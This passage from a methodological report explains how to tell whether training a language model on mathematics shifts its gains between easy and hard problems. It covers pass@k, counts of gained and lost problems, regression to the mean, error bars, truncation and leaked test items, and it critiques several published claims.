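Testing at large k takes more compute than any other part of the plan. With 256 attempts at each of the 500 problems in the opening example, testing one checkpoint takes 128,000 rollouts. Making 256 attempts at each of the 100 hard problems and eight at each of the others takes 28,800.

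Testing several checkpoints can show when to stop training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained with a method that gives less weight to correct rollouts and more to wrong ones, and compared stopping after 5 passes with stopping after 20. On OlympiadBench, the shorter run had a higher pass@256 (77.4% versus 73.7%) but a lower pass@1 (36.3% versus 38.5%).

### Which problems were gained and lost

Even within a band, a steady total can hide losses. In one comparison by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 12 language questions before training and 12 after, but only 10 were the same, so it had gained two and lost two.

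Software developers face a similar problem when they replace one model with another. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the fraction of all test cases that are negative flips. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides this rate by the new model's error rate, which gives the share of the new model's errors that the old model would have avoided.

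Negative flips are common even when training clearly helps. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, found that OpenR1-Qwen-7B scored 56.6% on OlympiadBench, compared with 42.5% for its base model. But it failed some questions that the base model had solved, and these made up 9.2% of the test. It must therefore have newly solved questions making up 23.3% of the test. About a fifth of its errors were on questions that the base model got right.

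With many attempts per problem, an evaluator can make the kind of four-way count that Wu, Xuan and colleagues made for ProRL. They also made one after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of mathematics problems in two ways. The results on Minerva, with 256 attempts per problem, were:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 36.03% | 66.91% | 154 | 28 | 18 | 72 |
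| DAPO | 40.81% | 55.15% | 138 | 12 | 34 | 88 |

DAPO scores better than supervised training on one attempt per problem, but the model trained with it lost the ability to solve nearly twice as many problems and learned to solve fewer than half as many.

When training has several stages, the same table can show whether gains last. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) tracks the questions that the model began to answer correctly after one stage and checks whether it still does after the next.

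A gained-and-lost table needs no extra rollouts if the evaluator keeps the result for each problem. Its main weakness is that some problems switch between right and wrong by chance, especially when each model gives only one answer. Li, Xu and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training and tested one greedy answer per question at each of eight checkpoints. The final model answered 39.7% of OlympiadBench questions correctly, but 58.7% were answered correctly by at least one checkpoint. The researchers interpret the difference as forgetting, though eight answers also give eight chances to be right. On GPQA-Diamond, the figures were 33.8% and 74.7%, but each question has four options, so eight random guesses would include the right answer 90% of the time.

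Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, try to subtract the flips that come from guessing. If accuracy is a before training and b afterwards, on questions with m options, they subtract

(1 − a)/(m − 1) × (1 − b).

For a fall from 80% to 70% with four options, this comes to 2 points, although the paper's own example implies about 4.

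The correction is probably too small. Suppose a model scores 80% twice on a test of four-choice questions without learning or forgetting anything. It knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the other 26.7%, so about 5% of the questions (26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4) go from right to wrong by chance. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points because it treats guessed questions as no more likely than others to be answered wrong the second time.

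### Skills that the training left out

Training can improve a model's mathematics while making it worse at following instructions or admitting ignorance. Mathematics scores don't show these losses, even when the problems are grouped by difficulty, so evaluators also need to test skills that the training didn't practise, both before and after it. Each test can be small, but evaluators will miss losses in skills they don't think to test.

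Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 benchmarks, which they divided into nearly 100 subjects. Base models trained on worked reasoning gained most in mathematics and logic. Losses were generally low, but moderate for general knowledge and large for questions about culture. An average over all subjects would have combined these gains and losses into a single number.

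A lower score doesn't always mean that a model has lost knowledge. Researchers found that models specialised for programming sometimes answered a simple factual question and then continued with code, which made the intended answer hard to identify. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced this problem. Evaluators should therefore read some of the answers newly marked wrong before concluding that the model has lost a skill.

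Many open-ended skills have no right-or-wrong check. For these, *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) scores the old and new models' outputs against a reference, then reports how many outputs got worse and by how much on average. It also counts cases where the new model replaces one wrong answer with another, since people may have learned to work around the old mistake. These cases matter to users but are less useful for measuring gains and losses in ability.

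Software can also find weak skills within an existing benchmark. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill each question needs, groups similar descriptions into a tree that runs from broad skills to narrow ones, and calculates accuracy on each branch. On MATH, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems on counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of those on geometric relationships that need trigonometry.

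EvalTree tests whether accuracy on a branch is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports the branch as a weakness only if all of its sufficiently large sub-branches also fall below the threshold, so one weak topic in algebra isn't enough to mark all of algebra as weak. An evaluator could apply the same tree to two checkpoints and look for branches with more losses than gains. But the method doesn't correct for the number of tests, so with 100 branches and a 5% false-alarm rate, about five would look weak by chance.

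### Evidence from the training loop

Two further measurements help explain a change. The first is the share of the training data that comes from each band. In rejection fine-tuning, the evaluator counts correct answers, and in GRPO, groups with both right and wrong rollouts. The training loop already produces these records, so counting them takes almost no extra work.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence that this balance matters. They trained each copy of the model only on groups of eight rollouts with a particular number of successes. Training on groups with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks, while training on groups with more successes could lower it. Unlike GRPO, this method gave every wrong rollout a negative reward, so the model could learn even from groups with no successes. But data shares alone aren't enough to tell whether a model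 is getting better at hard problems, since training on easy ones may also help.

The second measurement is the probability that the new model gives to the base model's correct answers. Nguyen, La and colleagues used it to look for interference. Calculating it for a few stored answers per problem takes much less computation than generating new ones. This probability can also fall because the new model has switched to another valid method, so the evaluator still needs pass rates.

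The base model has no correct answers to store for problems it never solves, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues used reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On AIME 2024 questions that a model stopped solving during training, the perplexity of Sonnet 4's reasoning rose from 1.70 to 2.12, meaning that the reasoning became less predictable to the model. On OlympiadBench questions that the model started solving, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38. Another model's reasoning may differ in style as well as method, so it is a rougher guide than the base model's own answers.

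### Telling four outcomes apart

The test scores separate four outcomes that can all raise the average:

| Outcome | Easy band, pass@1 | Hard band, pass@1 | Hard band, pass@k | Hard problems gained and lost | Untrained skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even progress | Up | Up | Up | More gained | Steady |
| Gains only on easy problems | Up | Steady | Steady | Similar numbers | Steady |
| Real loss on hard problems | Up | Down | Down | More lost | Steady |
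| One skill traded for another | Up | Up or steady | Up or steady | No excess of losses | Down |

A training run can produce more than one of these outcomes. It can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k in the hard band, as in the Cobalt example, when the model becomes reliable on a few hard problems but stops solving others.

Evidence from the loop then helps identify the cause. If few training examples come from hard problems but the model's earlier correct answers to them stay as probable as before, the model has probably just had too little practice on them. If those answers become less probable and pass rates fall too, interference is more likely.

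### What developers publish

DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-R1 gives accuracy on each difficulty level of the MATH benchmark during training, which shows that a developer can publish results by both difficulty and checkpoint. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Ma and colleagues give scores on several skills before and after the specialist models were combined. These examples don't show how common such reporting was among leading developers in 2026.

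Outsiders can reconstruct gains and losses from results for individual questions, even without the model's answers, but not from average scores. Easy2Hard-Bench and the rankings by Kordi and colleagues both depended on a public leaderboard that released such results for thousands of models. A developer that wants to keep its test questions secret could still publish how many questions the model gained and lost in each difficulty band.

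### An example report

This invented report describes a mathematics training run. The evaluator sorted 600 test problems by the base model's pass rate, then had each model make 64 new attempts at each problem. Arrows show the change from the base model to the final one, or from the first round of training to the last.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass rate | 0.5 or more | 0.1 to 0.5 | below 0.1 |
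| Problems | 240 | 180 | 180 |
| pass@1 | 76% → 90% | 28% → 47% | 3% → 2% |
| pass@64 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99% | 55% → 43% |
| Problems gained / lost | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 12 / 33 |
| Gained / lost when sampling the base model twice | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 11 |
| Share of correct training answers | 77% → 71% | 21% → 28% | 2% → 1% |
| Change in log-probability of old correct answers, per token | +0.03 | 0.00 | −0.12 |

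| Untrained skill | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 81% | 79% |
| Recognising unanswerable questions | 42% | 18% |
| Answering factual questions | 63% | 62% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 97% | 96% |

Average pass@1 rose from 39.7% to 50.7%, with gains on easy and medium problems. On hard problems, the model gained 12, about as many as repeated sampling of the base model would produce, but lost 33, about three times as many. Its old correct answers to hard problems also became less probable, and very little of the training data came from hard problems. The most likely explanation is that training on easier problems interfered with performance on hard ones, and the model had too little practice on hard problems to offset this.

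The model also became much worse at recognising unanswerable questions, probably because every training problem had an answer. To test both explanations, the developer could repeat the run once with a larger share of hard problems and once with some unanswerable ones, keeping the total amount of training the same.

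## How can a real shift be told from a measurement artefact?

A difficulty band's score can change even when the model hasn't, because evaluators estimate it from a limited number of problems and attempts. The resulting error can create a false imbalance or hide a real one. Evaluators can check for this by testing the model twice in exactly the same way before self-training, since any difference between the two scores must be an artefact.

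Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested Qwen3-8B twice on 60 AIME problems with no training in between, making 128 attempts at each problem. The model never solved 25 of the problems in the first test, but it solved 7 of those 25 in the second. By the usual way of counting, its abilities had expanded. Similarly, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) found that most of a model's apparent losses on AIME problems it had once solved came from its failure to repeat its own answers.

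### Bands chosen by luck

Even without training, regression to the mean can make a model appear to improve on hard problems and forget how to solve easy ones. Suppose every problem in a set has a true pass rate of 0.3. The model attempts each problem eight times, and an evaluator labels as hard the ones it solves at most once. About a quarter of the problems get this label, and they average about 10% in those attempts. On a retest they score 30%, an apparent gain of 20 points. Problems that the model solved at least four times fall from 55% to 30%.

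Sorting by the base model's results therefore exaggerates gains on hard problems and can hide a real shift towards easy ones. Sorting by the trained model's results has the opposite effect, because problems on which the trained model scored well by chance end up in the easy group.

The remedy is to label problems with one set of attempts and measure them with another. In the example, the base model would score 30% on the "hard" group in new attempts, the same as after training.

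New attempts remove the bias but don't correct the labels. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) called a MATH problem hard if Qwen2.5-0.5B solved it in at most a tenth of its attempts. They then estimated how much the hard sets from two independent labellings of the same model would overlap, dividing the number of problems in both sets by the number in either. The estimated overlap was 63% with eight attempts per problem, 73% with 16 and 88% with 128. Wrongly labelled problems make real differences between difficulty bands look smaller.

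Zero successes are also weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Chakma and colleagues applied an earlier study's rule for setting aside problems that earn no reward during training. The rule removed 218 problems, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 later attempts. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) also warns against discarding such problems.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain every mixed result. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), questions with low initial accuracy mostly improved between model versions and those with high accuracy mostly got worse, as regression predicts. But Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen 3 did the reverse. Regression alone would not make different models improve in different subjects.

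### How large a change must be

If a model's accuracy on n problems is a, the standard error is roughly √(a(1 − a)/n). MATH-500 has 43 problems at level 1 and 134 at level 5. The standard error is 4.6 percentage points at 90% accuracy on level 1, and 4.3 points at 50% accuracy on level 5.

A comparison of two models has more error than either score alone. If we treat the scores as independent, a change has to exceed about 13 points at level 1 or 12 at level 5 to be statistically significant at the 5% threshold. An imbalance is the difference between two such changes, so it has to exceed about 17 points. A single test of MATH-500 therefore can't show that level 1 gained five points more than level 5.

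Even these figures are slightly optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The usual formula also gives a margin of error of zero when a model answers every question correctly. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For a model that answers all 43 of 43 questions correctly, the Wilson interval is about 92% to 100%.

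### Comparing the same problems many times

Evaluators can detect much smaller changes if they compare the two models problem by problem and average over repeated attempts. Pairing removes the variation due to some problems being harder than others, and averaging reduces the effect of chance on each problem's score. The paired standard error is the standard deviation of the per-problem changes divided by √n, where n is the number of problems.

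This table applies the method to the 134 level 5 problems. It assumes an average pass rate of 0.5, an average p(1 − p) of 0.15, and true changes that vary between problems with a standard deviation of 15 points:

| Comparison | Standard error of the change | Change needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, 1 attempt per problem | 6.1 points | 12.0 points |
| Paired, 1 attempt | 4.9 points | 9.6 points |
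| Paired, 8 attempts | 2.1 points | 4.1 points |
| Paired, 64 attempts | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |

The first eight attempts help most. After that, the main source of error is the choice of problems, which further attempts can't reduce.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that pairing and averaging reduced the smallest significant difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 11 points to between 2 and 4 for models near 50% accuracy. Wang also points out that the choice of problems matters only if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about other similar problems.

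Repeated attempts at one problem are not independent evidence about a whole band. With 64 attempts at each of 134 problems, the standard error of the band's accuracy is about 2.8 points under the assumptions in the table. A formula that treated all 8,576 attempts as independent would put it at 0.5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for grouped data, and the software library *evalci* (2026) accounts for the grouping by resampling whole questions instead of single answers.

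Counts of gained and lost problems need their own baseline. Xu and colleagues combined eleven evaluations of the untrained model (1,408 attempts per problem) and tested each problem's later results against the combined results. They found no gains when they applied this test to the untrained model itself. They found gains on 8 to 11 of the 22 hardest AIME problems after training on a stronger model's solutions, but on at most two after training on the model's own answers. On the ten problems the untrained model never solved, the difference between the two kinds of training was not statistically significant.

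The same controls confirmed that self-training can cause real losses. On 1,163 MATH problems, a model trained on its own correct answers went from mostly right to mostly wrong on 106, compared with about 8 for an untrained model. The trained model's average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points. The researchers had chosen problems of middling difficulty, where such changes are easiest to see, so the share of losses would probably be smaller on an ordinary test.

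### Repeating the training and counting the tests

None of these error bars accounts for random variation between training runs. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on its own majority answers, in one run it lost about half as many problems as it gained, but in two others it lost more than it gained. They recommend at least three runs, all scored on the same problems.

A real shift should also affect the same problems when training is repeated. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared independent reinforcement learning runs and found that gains on individual problems were highly repeatable for a given base model. A perfect prediction would have had a correlation of about 0.9 with the measured gains, so noise was a small part of them. Between two different base models, the gains on problems that both sometimes solved had a correlation of only 0.25. This check needs separate baseline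 attempts for each run, because an unlucky baseline shared by every run would produce the same false gain in all of them.

Testing many bands raises the risk of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, testing five independent bands at a 5% threshold gives a 23% chance that at least one looks significant. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6, only the first two bands pass. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings, the third would also pass.

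### Points, ratios and log-odds

Whether easy or hard problems gained more can depend on the scale. The log-odds of a success rate p are log(p/(1 − p)), and these three changes are equal only in points:

| Change | Points | Ratio of success rates | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 1.06 | 0.75 |

Percentage points show how many more problems the model solves, but a band at 95% can gain only five. Ratios make gains look larger in bands that start low. Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike. They also match the simplified model of training in which each problem's log-odds is a separate adjustable number.

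A conclusion is safest when it holds on all three scales. During DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, accuracy rose more on level 5 MATH problems than on level 4 problems in points (35 versus 17), as a ratio (1.64 versus 1.22) and in log-odds (2.0 versus 1.7).

The scale matters more for Xu and colleagues' results. Training on the stronger model's solutions raised the log-odds of solving the hardest problems by 1.91 more than for the other problems, so the odds grew by a factor 6.8 times as large. Training on majority answers raised the log-odds for the hardest problems by only 0.21 more, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 1.03. Self-training may therefore have multiplied the odds by a similar factor on hard and easier problems, even though nearly all the detectable gains were on easier ones.

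### Answers cut short

A limit on answer length can make a problem look hard when the model only needs a longer answer. If a model would solve a problem 60% of the time but the limit cuts off half of the attempts that would have succeeded, its measured pass rate is 30%. Qu and colleagues guarded against this in *POPE* by allowing up to 32,000 tokens when they selected hard problems. They found that problems that look hard only because of a short limit are usually easy to train on, since the model learns to shorten its reasoning.

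Training can also change the length of answers, so the same length limit may affect a model differently before and after. In one of Xu and colleagues' runs, the model picked up a stronger model's wordy style. The share of answers cut off rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, which made the most effective training method appear to be the most harmful.

The limit on answer length doesn't always affect which problems count as hard. When Chakma and colleagues raised theirs from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, the share of answers cut off fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the set of hard problems changed no more than it did when they repeated the test with the old limit. Evaluators should report the share cut off in each difficulty band at each checkpoint, and retest with a higher limit if that share changes. Leaving out unfinished answers can still distort the results, because the model is more likely to finish easier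 problems.

### Leaked and faulty problems

A model may have seen a test problem and its answer during earlier training, which makes the problem look easier than it is. Xu and colleagues consider MATH-500 thoroughly contaminated in this way, so they report results separately for AIME 2026, which was held after their model's training data cutoff.

Faulty problems matter more as models improve. Suppose 10 of 500 problems have wrong reference answers. If a model fails 200 problems, the faulty ones make up at most 5% of its failures, but if it fails only 15, including all 10 faulty ones, they make up two-thirds. Its "hard" band would then show little progress, however well it reasoned.

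Automatic scoring can have the same effect. Wu and colleagues' paper on UniEvo-VL cites a case in which people judged 96.7% of an image generator's pictures correct on GenEval, but the automatic score was 82.1%. If the people were right, at least four-fifths of the recorded failures were scoring errors. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of the unsolved problems by hand before concluding that a model can't solve them.

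### Two published claims

In their study of primacy bias, Nguyen and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning mainly improves easy problems, even when a model trains only on hard ones. The size of the gap they report between easy and hard problems is unreliable, because they sorted problems by the trained model's accuracy, and gains on individual problems tend to repeat from run to run. Their 3,072-token limit may also have made problems with long solutions look harder. The order of improvement has better support, since Qu and colleagues grouped problems using the base model and also found that easier problems improved first.

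They also claim that training on hard problems expands what a model can solve. Qwen2.5-3B's gain of 0.2 points in pass@128 on MATH-500 is far smaller than the unpaired standard error of about 1.4 points. The steady rise on problems the base model had never solved is stronger evidence. Regression to the mean would also have raised the scores of the copy trained on all the problems, but that copy showed no comparable rise. This part of the claim is largely supported, though it still needs to be tested with repeated training runs.

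Wu and colleagues claim that UniEvo-VL improved an image generator mostly on hard prompts, with small losses on easy ones. They sorted the prompts by the same baseline ratings they used as starting scores, so regression to the mean would produce both effects. The hard groups were also small, with 51, 144 and 24 of the 500 prompts in the three tasks.

The smallest group, 24 of 500 prompts, came from the text-rendering task, where the pattern may be entirely an artefact. If the average over all 500 prompts doesn't change, a rise of 40 points on those 24 balances a fall of about 2 points on the other 476, which is within the range of losses the researchers reported for easy prompts. On the full text-rendering test, the average rating went from 9.40 to 9.37 out of 10 after 200 updates without the extra check on revised prompts.

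The claim has stronger support on GenEval, where the average rating over all 553 prompts rose from 8.96 to 9.57. Regression to the mean can't raise an average over every prompt, and the easy prompts had little room to improve, so hard prompts probably did gain. The losses on easy prompts remain unproven for all three tasks. The researchers could test them by drawing a second set of images from the untrained generator and using the ratings of those images as the starting scores.
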